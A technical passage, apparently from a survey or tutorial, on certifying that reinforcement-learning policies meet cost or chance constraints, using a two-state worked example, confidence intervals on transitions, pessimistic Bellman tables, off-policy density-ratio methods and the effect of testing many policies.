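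An error in the kernel therefore affects the cost only if it moves probability between states with different future costs. If both hazard rates are really 0.0304 higher than estimated, the even mix has V(H) − V(N) = 0.929, and its cost rises by 0.9 × 0.9528 × 0.0304 × 0.929 = 0.024, to 0.071. The general bound used 10 for this difference in future costs.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, use the same identity for episodes of H steps. The earlier DOPE algorithm replaced V with its maximum, H. Yu and colleagues instead use the fact that the variances of future cost over an episode add up to at most 2H², not H³, so future cost can't vary widely at every step. This reduces the main factor in their allowance for kernel error from 2H to 8√H, which is smaller when H exceeds 16.

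*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) proves that with n samples per state-action pair, the error in a policy's total cost is at most √(32|S|H³/n), where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps. For two states, two actions, ten steps and a 5% failure probability, this bound applies only above about 10 million samples per pair. Such bounds are useful for showing how errors grow with the size of the problem, but for a certificate it is better to compute the worst cost directly.

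### A linear program for the worst cost

If the kernel is unknown, the flow constraints multiply two unknowns, the occupancy of a pair and its transition probabilities. The extended linear program avoids this by treating each product as one variable. Let z(s,a,s′) be the discounted share of steps on which the system is in s, takes a and moves to s′, and write z(s,a) for its sum over s′. The constraints are

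$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_a z(s,a) &= (1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}z(s',a',s),\\
\ell(s'\mid s,a)\,z(s,a) &\le z(s,a,s') \le u(s'\mid s,a)\,z(s,a),\\
z(s,a) &= \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{a'}z(s,a'),
\end{aligned}$$

with no negative entries. The first line is the flow constraint. The second keeps each transition probability between the lower end ℓ and the upper end u of its confidence interval. The third fixes the policy. The worst cost is the maximum of Σc(s,a)z(s,a).

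Yu and colleagues state the first two kinds of constraint for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. Zuo and Stradi (2026) add the third in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* and prove that every solution corresponds to a kernel within the intervals. Dividing z(s,a,s′) by z(s,a) recovers the transition probabilities. When z(s,a) is zero, any row within the intervals can be used.

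If the true kernel lies within all the intervals, the policy's true occupancy measure is a feasible solution, so the maximum cost is at least the true cost. The certificate's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that the true kernel lies outside some interval.

The tester has to solve the maximisation to the end, because a solver that stops early may report a cost below the maximum. The following recursion avoids the problem:

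$$U(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')U(s')\Big].$$

The maximum is over all rows p within the intervals for (s,a). To find it, the tester gives each successor its lower limit and then assigns the remaining probability to the successors with the highest future cost, up to their upper limits. If U starts at 1/(1−γ) in every state, it stays an upper bound after every round.

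For the two-state problem, we divide δ = 0.05 equally between the two upper limits. Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of √(ln 40/4000) = 0.0304, so the hazard rates are at most 0.0404 and 0.1304. The even mix enters H from N with the average of these probabilities, 0.0854, which gives a worst cost of

$$\frac{0.9\times0.0854}{1+0.9\times0.0854}=0.071.$$

Lower confidence bounds, which have their own 5% failure probability, show only that the cost is at least 0.030, so the verdict is "unresolved". The same 4,000 samples are enough to certify the always-slow policy, which has a worst-case cost of 0.035, and to show that the always-fast policy violates the safety limit, with a cost of at least 0.059.

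### Searching for a policy with the same program

Learning algorithms often solve this linear program without the constraint that fixes the policy. The solver then chooses both the policy and the kernel to maximise reward while keeping the cost within the limit, so it picks a kernel in which hazards are rare. This helps exploration because the algorithm tries policies that might be both safe and rewarding. But it does not certify the policy, because the cost is guaranteed to be within the limit only under the most favourable kernel.

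In the two-state problem, suppose the operator again earns a reward for every fast move. With the same radius of 0.0304, the program can use a hazard rate of 0 for slow moves and 0.070 for fast ones. It then returns a policy that goes fast 84% of the time, with a computed cost of exactly 0.05. Under the true rates, the policy's cost is 0.072.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use such an optimistic program because every policy may look unsafe under the estimated kernel alone. They guarantee that, with high probability, the returned policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. This requires enough samples for all the remaining kernels to give nearly the same cost. With fewer samples, the program still returns a policy, but that policy can exceed the limit by more than ε.

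Yu and colleagues keep the optimistic kernel but add a margin to every cost, large enough to cover the difference between that kernel and the true one. A policy that meets the limit with the margin therefore also meets it under the true kernel. Early on, the margin makes every policy appear to exceed the limit, so the algorithm runs a baseline policy known to be safe. But the margin in their theorem is so large that, in their experiment, the program would never have a solution. With three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes, one term of the margin alone would be over 100,000 per step, while the cost of an entire episode is at most 30. The experiment, in which their algorithm had lower regret than DOPE and no violations, presumably used smaller constants, which the theorem does not cover.

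Zuo and Stradi separate the two uses clearly. Their algorithm first solves an optimistic program to find a policy that might have a large margin. It then fixes that policy and computes its worst cost w over all the remaining kernels. If w exceeds the limit b, the algorithm can still try the policy in some episodes by mixing it with a baseline whose cost is at most β. At the start of each episode, it picks the baseline with probability

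$$\lambda=\frac{w-b}{w-\beta}.$$

With always slow as the baseline, β = 0.035, and the even mix has w = 0.071, so the baseline runs in about 59% of episodes. The mixture's expected cost is at most 0.05, even though the even mix remains unresolved. As in the earlier example, this controller picks a policy at random at the start of each episode, so the limit applies to the average over all episodes. The guarantee no longer applies if the operator removes the baseline.

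### What exact intervals change

The other two confidence bounds from the previous section suit rare hazards better than Hoeffding's inequality. The table compares all three for the same counts of 20 and 200. The last column gives the largest share of fast moves a policy can have and still be certified. If the kernel were known exactly, this share would be about 54%.

| Interval | Highest hazard rate, slow | Highest hazard rate, fast | Worst cost, even mix | Largest certified share of "fast" |
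|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0404 | 0.1304 | 0.071 | 20% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0217 | 0.1250 | 0.062 | 36% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0154 | 0.1140 | 0.055 | 44% |

Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals more than double the certified share, but the even mix is still unresolved. If the observed rates stayed the same, its worst-case cost would fall to the limit of 0.05 at about 13,700 samples per action with Clopper–Pearson intervals and about 152,000 with Hoeffding intervals.

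With Clopper–Pearson bounds, the model requires about 27,000 transitions in all, compared with 144,000 steps for the geometric draws in the previous section. It requires less data because every sampled transition helps estimate a hazard rate, while a geometric draw records only the cost of its last step. The model also relies on more assumptions, including that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

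The two intervals cover every mix of the two actions, which makes them wider than necessary for any single policy. The worst case puts both rates at their upper limits, but two independent estimates are unlikely to both be that wrong. A tester interested only in the even mix could bound the average of the two rates directly, which would take roughly 5,600 samples per action.

The list of possible successors can affect the bound more than the choice of interval does, because an irreversible failure that never occurs in the data can still account for a large part of the bound. Suppose the tester cannot rule out that a move from N wrecks the system permanently, at a cost of 1 per step, but none of the 4,000 samples shows this. With δ divided among four upper limits, the exact interval allows a wreck probability of up to 0.0022 per move. The worst cost of the even mix then rises from 0.055 to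 0.073, which is above the Hoeffding figure.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' intervals are too narrow for transitions like this. If a transition does not occur in n samples, their interval's upper end is 2 ln(4/δ′)/(3n), where δ′ is the failure probability for that interval. At δ′ = 0.0002, a transition with a probability just above this upper end goes unseen about 0.14% of the time, which is nearly seven times δ′. Yu and colleagues use a larger constant, which avoids the error. Their transitions come from episodes, so the number of samples for each state-action pair is random. They make the intervals hold after every episode by including the number of episodes in the logarithm.

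### The pessimistic Bellman certificate

The extended linear program bounds expected cost. For a chance constraint with budget d and largest acceptable share η of overspending episodes, Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state and assume the worst plausible transition at every step. Their certificate for a given policy takes four steps:

1. Choose an allowance α for late costs and a horizon T = ⌈ln(1/((1−γ)α))/(1−γ)⌉. The costs after step T then add up to at most α.
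2. Measure the budget in units of a small width g. Round the starting budget (d−α)/g down to a whole number, and round each charge γᵗc(s,a)/g up.
3. Build a table of violation probabilities for every state, remaining budget and time. At time T the entry is 1 if the budget is exhausted and 0 otherwise. Working backwards, each earlier entry is the largest average of the next entries over all plausible rows for the action that the policy takes.
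4. Average the entries for the starting states at time 0 and the full budget. Certify the policy if the result is at most η.

The rounding can only overstate the violation probability. If an episode stays within the rounded budget up to time T, its true cost so far is at most d−α, and later costs cannot raise the total above d. A safe policy whose episodes often end just under budget may therefore fail certification, even if the tester knows the kernel exactly.

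A row p is plausible if its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the observed frequencies is small:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p\big)\le\theta=\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(|S||A|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here |A| is the number of actions and k again bounds the number of successors. KL divergence measures how different two distributions are, and its value depends on their order. Putting the observed frequencies first allows a plausible row to give some probability to states that never appeared in the samples, while the reverse order would exclude every such row.

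For the two sampled rows with k = 2, these sets allow hazard rates up to 0.0245 and 0.1349. The worst expected cost of the even mix is 0.067, which is between the Hoeffding and Bernstein figures. If a permanent wreck is also possible, k becomes 3. The always-slow policy then has a worst cost of at least 0.085, so even its safety is unresolved.

### Why one set of samples covers every policy

Lu and Yi divide δ among the rows of the transition model rather than among the policies, as testing each policy separately would require. A problem with 100 states and two actions has 200 rows but 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, even without counting those that depend on time or remaining budget. The only random event in their proof is that every true row lies in its plausible set, which has probability at least 1−δ no matter which policies the tester later considers.

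The rest of the proof is by backward induction on time. At time T, the pessimistic table equals the true one. Suppose every pessimistic entry at time t + 1 is at least as large as the true entry. Then averaging these pessimistic entries over the true row gives at least the true probability at time t. The maximum over plausible rows is at least as large as this average, because the true row is one of them, so each pessimistic entry at time t is also at least as large as the true one. The same therefore holds at every time back to 0.

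Tracking time and remaining budget makes the table larger but requires no more samples. The tester can calculate the new budget from the current budget and the cost of the state and action, so the only unknown is the original transition row. The argument also holds for a policy that an optimiser chose using the samples.

The maximisation may use different rows for the same pair at different times or budgets, although the true row never changes. This keeps the calculation simple but makes the result more conservative.

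### The guarantee and its assumptions

Lu and Yi's learning algorithm uses this certificate to search a fixed class of deterministic policies for the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass. Suppose the class contains a policy whose rounded violation probability is below the limit by at least m. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm then returns a policy that meets the original chance constraint and earns at most ε less than the best policy with that margin. (Any error in the search is added to ε.) Apart from logarithmic factors, the total number of sampled transitions this requires is proportional to

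$$k\,|S||A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)m^2}\right).$$

The first term is for estimating reward and the second for certifying safety. The same paper proves a matching lower bound for fixed k.

The safety term grows with the square root of the horizon T because KL divergences add up over the steps of an episode, and the error in a violation probability is at most the square root of half their sum. The certificate therefore exceeds the true rounded probability by at most 2√(Tθ/2). Adding up a separate error for each step would make the safety term proportional to T.

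The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The tester has a generative model. Sampling every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones, is usually possible only in a simulator, and the certificate then applies to the simulator's kernel.
- No pair has more than k successors, and the tester knows k. If k is too low, the plausible sets may be too small and the certificate invalid. With large k they become too wide to be useful.
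- A planning oracle can find the best policy that passes. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard even with known, deterministic transitions.

Certifying a single given policy requires only the table, not the oracle. The theorem covers deterministic policies, but the backward argument also works for a randomised policy if each entry averages over the policy's actions.

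### Experiments with the certificate

Lu and Yi first test the algorithm on an artificial problem with eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action. At most 13% of episodes may have a discounted cost above 0.5. They sample 16 rows and run 150 trials at each sample size. With 500 or 1,000 samples per row, the algorithm never returns a policy. With 2,000, it returns a policy in 30 of the 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more it always does.

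All 1,830 returned policies meet the true constraint, although the guarantee allowed a 5% failure probability. This suggests the certificate is quite conservative. With 8 million samples per row, the average reward is 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best safe policy in the class. A method that certifies the same constraint through expected cost and Markov's inequality reaches 3.908.

The second problem is more realistic. A battery in a simulated 14-bus power network charges, discharges or stays idle, and the cost measures how badly the power lines are overloaded. The discounted overload must not exceed 0.30 in more than 15% of episodes. The problem has 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies, and the table has about 1.7 million entries per policy. The rounding and the allowance for late costs use up at most 0.077 of the 0.30 budget.

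| Samples per state-action pair | Bellman certificate | Expected-cost method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No policy in any of 60 trials | No policy |
| 1,500 | A policy in 59 of 60 trials | No policy |
| 5,000 | The best safe candidate in all 60 trials | No policy |
| 10,000 | A policy in all 60 trials | No policy |
| 20,000 | A policy in all 60 trials | A policy in all 60 trials |

The Bellman certificate needs much less data here, but the gain in reward is small. The best safe candidate earns 4.464, compared with 4.452 for the best single candidate that meets the expected-cost condition. Even 1,500 samples per pair is 1.32 million transitions, which is reasonable to collect from a simulator but not from a real power network.

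The theorem would have been little help in planning this experiment. At 1,500 samples, it allows the certificate to exceed the true rounded probability by 1.4, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. With the experiment's margin of 0.0035, the proof's condition on sampling error would require about 10 billion samples per pair. The computed table is much tighter because it uses the actual transition estimates and the costs that follow from each state.

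## Certifying from data another policy collected

Collecting fresh episodes means running the policy before anyone has shown it to be safe. A simulator avoids this risk, but many systems have no faithful simulator. The tester may then have only logs from the policy already in use, called the behaviour policy (π_D). These logs record the behaviour policy's costs, so the tester has to reweight the data to estimate the new policy's costs. This is called off-policy evaluation.

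In the two-state problem, suppose the behaviour policy goes fast 25% of the time. Its cost is 0.0284, under the limit of 0.05. The tester wants to use logs from this policy to evaluate two others, the even mix (true cost 0.0472) and always fast (0.0826).

### Weighting whole episodes

Importance weighting multiplies the cost of each logged episode by

$$W=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

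The tester weights each episode's cost by the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, which collected the data. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel, so the tester does not need to know them. The expected value of the weighted cost is exactly the new policy's expected cost. This requires the tester to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

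For the even mix, each fast move in the logs multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.25 = 2, and each slow move multiplies it by 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The average factor is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1, but the average squared factor is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 4/9 = 4/3. After n decisions in N, the mean weight is still 1, while the mean squared weight is (4/3)ⁿ.

| Decisions in N | Weight if a quarter are fast | Largest possible weight | Mean squared weight |
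|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.073 | 1 million | 315 |
| 100 | 0.000002 | 10³⁰ | 3 trillion |

With 100 decisions per episode, most episodes have weights near zero, and the mean weight of 1 comes from rare episodes with enormous weights. A sample of 1,000 episodes will probably miss them, and its weights usually average less than 0.05. The estimated cost is then far too low, so a safety test could pass an unsafe policy.

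The growth depends on how much the policies differ. If the new policy went fast 30% of the time instead of 50%, the mean squared weight after 100 decisions would be only 3.8. Weighting each step's cost by only the decisions up to that step also slows the growth, since later decisions cannot affect that cost. For the even mix, the mean square of the discounted weights then grows by about 6% per step, which is much slower but still unbounded.

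### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used weighted episodes to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return. Earlier off-policy methods estimated the return but did not measure confidence in the estimate.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound simply, but its radius is proportional to the largest possible weighted cost. With 20 decisions per episode, a radius of 0.05 would require more than 10¹⁴ episodes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. This is risky for costs, because a sample that misses the heavily weighted episodes often has both a low average and a low variance.

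A tester can avoid this problem by bounding the complement of the cost. Let C be an episode's normalised cost and G = 1 − C. Since the weights W average 1, the expected value of W·G is 1 minus the policy's cost, so a lower bound on it gives an upper bound on the cost. The tester can cap every W·G at a number K chosen in advance. Capping can only reduce the expected value, so the lower bound remains valid. Hoeffding's inequality then depends on K instead of the largest weight. If the sample misses the heavily weighted episodes, the average of W·G is close to 0, the cost bound is close to 1, and the verdict is "unresolved" instead of a false pass.

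Other methods reduce the variance but have weaker guarantees. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes biases the estimate, but often gives it much lower variance, and the estimate still converges to the right value (*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound for this estimate, but only for problems with one decision per episode. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines learned transition models with data resampling, and describes the resulting intervals as approximate.

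Unlike the methods that follow, whole-episode weights apply to an episode's total cost, so they can also test a chance constraint. Chandak and colleagues bound the probability that the total stays below each of several thresholds. Because this probability cannot fall as the threshold rises, those bounds also limit it at the values in between. The bounds hold even if the logs omit part of the system's state. Chandak and colleagues add that variance that grows exponentially with the horizon may be unavoidable in such problems.

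### Density ratios

If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the tester can reweight individual state-action pairs instead of episodes. Let d_D(s,a) be the frequency of a pair in the data. The density ratio is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)},$$

and the policy's cost is the average of w(s,a)c(s,a) over the data.

Suppose the logged pairs are independent draws from the behaviour policy's occupancy measure.

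| Pair | Frequency in the data | Occupancy of the even mix | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, slow | 0.7287 | 0.4764 | 0.65 |
| N, fast | 0.2429 | 0.4764 | 1.96 |
| H | 0.0284 | 0.0472 | 1.66 |

No ratio exceeds 2, however long the episodes are. To certify the even mix, a tester who knew these ratios exactly would need about 27,000 logged pairs for the bound to typically equal the limit, compared with 16,000 geometric draws from the policy itself.

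But the ratio for H depends on how often each action leads to H, which the tester does not know. The flow constraints provide a way to estimate it. Replacing μ with w·d_D in the constraints, multiplying by any function f of the state and action, and summing over all pairs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)\{f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a')\}\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_0,a_0)].$$

Here s′ is the next state in the log, while a′ and a₀ are actions drawn from the new policy. The left side is an average over logged transitions, so the tester needs neither the kernel nor the behaviour policy's action probabilities. If f is 1 in H and 0 elsewhere, the equation for the even mix becomes

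$$0.0284\,w(H)=0.9\,(0.7287\times0.01\times0.65+0.2429\times0.1\times1.96),$$

which gives w(H) = 1.66.

With finitely many pairs, one such function per pair recovers all the flow constraints. The tester could instead put confidence intervals on the logged transition frequencies and compute the worst cost, as in the previous section. For the even mix, this gives a finite-sample certificate from roughly 45,000 independent logged transitions, so it is the better choice for small problems. Ratio methods are mainly useful when there are too many states to list.

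In large problems, a common approach is to search a family of ratios for one that keeps the largest violation of the equation small over a chosen family of functions f, called critics. The result can be wrong if the family of ratios does not contain the true one, or if the critics miss a violation, as the combined flow constraints described earlier can.

### CoinDICE

Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, build confidence intervals from these equations. (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation, the general name for methods that estimate density ratios.) They write the method for rewards, but it works the same way for costs:

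1. Give each of the n logged transitions a weight uᵢ, instead of the equal weights of 1/n. The weights sum to 1, and their divergence from equal weights is at most ξ/n.
2. Find the density ratio that satisfies the flow constraints on the reweighted data, and compute the policy's cost.
3. Take the lowest and highest costs over all permitted weights as the ends of the interval.

The bootstrap also reweights data by resampling it many times and solving the problem again for each resample. CoinDICE needs only two optimisations, one for each end of the interval. For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

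Dai and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches 95% as the number of independent transitions grows, provided the solution is unique. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the error at any particular sample size. The method reweights only logged transitions, so if H is not in the log, every reweighting gives a cost of zero and the upper bound is also zero. With 30 logged transitions, H is absent about 16% of the time. A tester who relied on the interval would then certify the always-fast policy, so the failure probability is at least three times the intended 5%.

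A second theorem covers finite samples but depends on the complexity of the families of ratios and critics. If each family has a complexity (VC dimension) of 3 and there are 10,000 transitions, ξ must be more than 1,700 instead of 3.84, even without the theorem's additive constant. Dai and colleagues say this version can be conservative, and they use the asymptotic one in their experiments.

When there are too many state-action pairs to give each its own constraint, the constraints can be combined using features. This allows more ratios, so the highest cost cannot fall, and the error is at most twice that of the best approximation to the policy's value function using those features. For a cost, this makes the upper end of the interval conservative, but it can also raise the lower end and produce a false "violated" result. The upper end is conservative only if the optimiser searches all nonnegative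 ratios and finds the maximum. A neural network can represent only some ratios, and training may stop before it reaches the maximum.

In experiments with a simple two-armed bandit and two small control problems, CoinDICE gave narrower intervals, with coverage closer to the intended level, than importance weighting with Bernstein bounds, Student's t or the bootstrap. Each coverage figure comes from 200 trials, so a measured 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Coverage was worse on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, which Dai and colleagues attribute to optimisation difficulties. They also had to use the median estimate from many networks trained on the off-policy data as the true value there, so the test could miss an error that all the networks share.

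*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) bounds the value function instead of the ratios. It searches a limited set of smooth functions for all those consistent with the data and reports the highest and lowest values among them. This guarantee also depends on the chosen set, because the bounds may be wrong if the true value function lies outside it.

Neither an asymptotic interval nor one that relies on an unchecked function class is enough for a certificate as defined here. Both are still useful for screening, for instance to decide which policy is worth a small supervised trial.

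### COptiDICE

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to train a policy from logs. The algorithm searches for the density ratios of a policy with high reward, subject to the flow constraints and a cost limit, and penalises ratios that move far from the data. The simplest version requires the estimated cost to be within the limit, but in the paper's experiments the policies it trained often exceeded the limit when run.

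They therefore replace the estimated cost with an upper estimate. It is the highest cost over reweightings p of the data whose KL divergence from the original data is at most ε:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_p[w(s,a)c(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,d_D)\le\varepsilon$$

and the flow constraints on the reweighted data. CoinDICE also searches over w, while COptiDICE uses the ratio from training and keeps it fixed here, which removes one layer of optimisation. A larger ε makes the policy more cautious.

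In 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1, Lee and colleagues tested methods on data from behaviour policies with costs of 0.09 and 0.11. With the unsafe behaviour policy, every method except COptiDICE severely exceeded the limit, because staying close to the data kept them close to an unsafe policy. COptiDICE generally met the limit on average, but gave up reward when there were few data.

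The upper estimate makes training more conservative, but it has no stated failure probability. Lee and colleagues treat ε as a setting to tune, while CoinDICE derives it from the sample size and the desired coverage. In a later benchmark, described below, COptiDICE's average cost was below the limit in only 12 of 38 tasks.

### A shortcut that breaks the flow constraints

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that a popular way to train these methods produces the wrong kind of ratio. The original algorithm learns a function v(s), which acts as a penalty for violating the flow constraint in state s. At the optimum, the derivative of the training objective with respect to each v(s) is zero, which gives

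$$(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}w(s',a')\,d_D(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')-\sum_a w(s,a)\,d_D(s,a)=0.$$

This is the flow constraint for s. The inflow term is there because v also appears in the objective at the next state of each transition.

The shortcut, called a semi-gradient, treats v at the next state as a constant when computing the derivative. Deep reinforcement learning often does this because it makes training more stable. The algorithms Kim and colleagues study also replace the starting distribution with the distribution of states in the data. The condition for the optimum then becomes

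$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_D(a\mid s)=1.$$

Without the inflow term, nothing links a state's weight to the states that lead to it. The resulting solution is a policy ratio, π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), which corrects how often the policy chooses each action in a state but not how often it reaches that state. The semi-gradient causes this flow violation, not the change in starting distribution.

In the two-state problem, the policy ratios for the always-fast policy are 4 for fast moves, 0 for slow moves and 1 for H, where there is no choice. The estimated cost is 0.0284 × 1 = 0.0284, the same as the behaviour policy's cost. Any new policy would get this estimate, so the always-fast policy would pass even though its true cost is 0.0826. The flow check detects the error because the weighted vector has a residual of 0.118 and a cost bound of 0.62.

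The shortcut became popular because it works well when there are no cost limits. To extract a policy, an algorithm needs only the relative weights of the actions in each state, which the policy ratio provides. The shortcut also avoids a problem in the original method, which can give every action in a state zero weight and leave the policy undefined there.

Kim and colleagues' correction keeps the policy ratio w(a|s) and adds a state ratio w(s). They find w(s) by solving the flow constraints for the extracted policy, then multiply the two ratios to get the full density ratio. For the always-fast policy, this gives w(H) = 2.91 and a cost of 0.0284 × 2.91 = 0.0826. When the state space is large, they must approximate the solution with a neural network. They also train a second network to estimate an average inside the objective, because using a single sample would introduce bias.

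Tests of the correction on three simulated robots compared estimated and actual discounted returns, and the table gives the root mean square errors. DualDICE is an earlier density-ratio method, and IHOPE is also designed to recover density ratios from policy ratios.

| Robot | Policy ratios alone | Corrected ratios | DualDICE | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 | 162.8 | 57.9 |
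| Walker2d | 111.6 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 90.0 |

The correction reduces the error by 70% to 92%, but the remaining error is still an unknown amount for any new policy.

The full algorithm, CORSDICE, uses the corrected ratios to estimate cost during training. It was the only method in the main comparison whose average cost stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark. The next table shows average costs as a multiple of the limit. "Safe imitation" copies only the logged trajectories that met the limit.

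| Tasks | COptiDICE | Safe imitation | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 1.78 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 1.58 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Safe imitation looks as good on these averages, but it exceeded the limit in eight individual tasks and earned less reward than CORSDICE in all three groups. CORSDICE sometimes came very close to the limit, with average costs of 0.99 in two tasks. Each figure is an average over five training seeds and 20 runs, so it does not certify any single trained policy.

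### Estimating ratios without Bellman completeness

Many off-policy methods alternate between updating an estimate by one step of the dynamics and fitting the result with a chosen family of functions. If the updated estimate falls outside the family, the fitting error can grow with every round. Proofs often rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, meaning that updating any function in the family gives another function in the family. This assumption is much stronger than assuming that the family contains the correct function.

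van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid the assumption with a method called FORE. It starts with a ratio of 1 for every pair. In each round, it moves the weighted data one step forward under the new policy, multiplies the result by γ and adds the starting distribution with weight 1−γ. It then fits the ratio in its family that is closest to the result in KL divergence. For the even mix, if every ratio is possible and there is no sampling error, the estimated cost starts at 0.0284, stays there for one round, and then goes to 0.0481, 0.0471 and 0.0472.

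The proof relies on measuring every error with the same KL divergence. Moving two distributions through the same dynamics cannot increase the divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting distribution multiplies that divergence by at most γ. If the family is convex on the log scale and contains the true ratio, fitting does not increase the estimate's divergence from it. After k rounds, the divergence from the true ratio is therefore at most γᵏ times its initial value. If the family only approximates the true ratio, the remaining error is proportional to the best approximation error divided by 1−γ.

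In one experiment, a standard method's error grew by a factor of 2.1 each round, even though its function family contained the true value function. Weighting the method with FORE's ratios reduced the factor to 0.80, so the error shrank. In another experiment, with 10,000 transitions, FORE had the lowest ratio error of three methods. A minimax method still estimated the policy's value more accurately (an error of 0.319, compared with FORE's 0.428), so a better ratio estimate does not always give a better cost estimate.

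FORE also has a finite-sample error bound, but a tester usually cannot compute its constants from the logs, because they depend on assumed limits on the ratios, the coverage of the data and the size of the family. The bound describes how the error shrinks with more data, but it does not provide a radius to add to an estimated cost. FORE weakens the assumptions needed to estimate the ratios, but without such a radius its estimate cannot certify that the policy is safe.

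### Pairs that never appear in the data

All these methods require coverage, meaning that the data contain every pair the new policy visits. Suppose the behaviour policy always goes slow and the tester wants to certify the even mix. The density ratio for fast moves is 0.4764/0, which is undefined. If fast moves never led to H, the even mix's cost would be 0.0045, and if they always did, it would be 0.3125. Both cases produce the same logs, so the cost is not identified, and no amount of data from the behaviour policy can show whether it is within the limit of 0.05. The verdict has to be "unresolved" unless a worst-case bound is below the limit.

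van der Laan and Kallus derive a worst-case bound by following the new policy only until it first reaches a pair that the data do not cover. Let C_cov be the normalised cost before that point and m the share of discounted time that the policy has spent by then. If costs lie between 0 and 1,

$$C_{\text{cov}}\le\langle c,\mu_\pi\rangle\le C_{\text{cov}}+(1-m).$$

The value before stopping is a lower bound, which is conservative for rewards but optimistic for costs. The even mix has a cost of 0.0008 before its first fast move, and reporting that figure would make it look far safer than always slow. Its upper bound is 0.91, because half of the episodes leave the covered pairs at the first decision.

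The estimator for the stopped occupancy uses a classifier trained to recognise uncovered pairs and refitted in every round. In experiments with incomplete coverage and 10,000 samples, the median error in the stopped value was 0.0067, compared with 0.315 for ordinary FORE, which assumes full coverage. The estimate of m is also subject to error, and the upper bound may be too low if the classifier mistakes an uncovered pair for a covered one.

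Even with perfect knowledge of the covered pairs, the tester can certify only small departures from the policy that collected the data. With data only from always slow, the worst-case bound stays within 0.05 only if the new policy goes fast in at most 0.4% of its decisions in N. If the tester also knows that a fast move can lead only to N or H, and that H always releases the system after one step, this maximum rises to 4.9%. If the kernel were known, it would be 54%. To certify a policy that goes fast more often than the worst-case bound allows, the operator needs data that includes fast moves.

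## Keeping the guarantee when policies are selected and tests repeated

Each test so far concerns one policy that the operator chose before anyone looked at the test data. In practice, a training run produces many versions of a policy, and the operator wants to deploy the best one that passes. Suppose twenty versions all have a cost just above the limit of 0.05, and the tester runs a valid test on each, with new episodes and δ = 0.05. If each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one unsafe version passes 64% of the time.

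### How selection breaks a valid test

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false pass among several tests. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this rate as 1 − (1 − δ)^N for N independent tests. At δ = 0.05, it exceeds one half once N reaches 14.

Tests that share data are not independent. If the twenty versions behave almost identically and the tester evaluates them on the same logs, they pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one false pass stays near 5%. At the other extreme, no two false passes coincide, and the chance is 20 × 0.05, or 100%. A tester who does not know how the tests depend on one another has to allow for this worst case.

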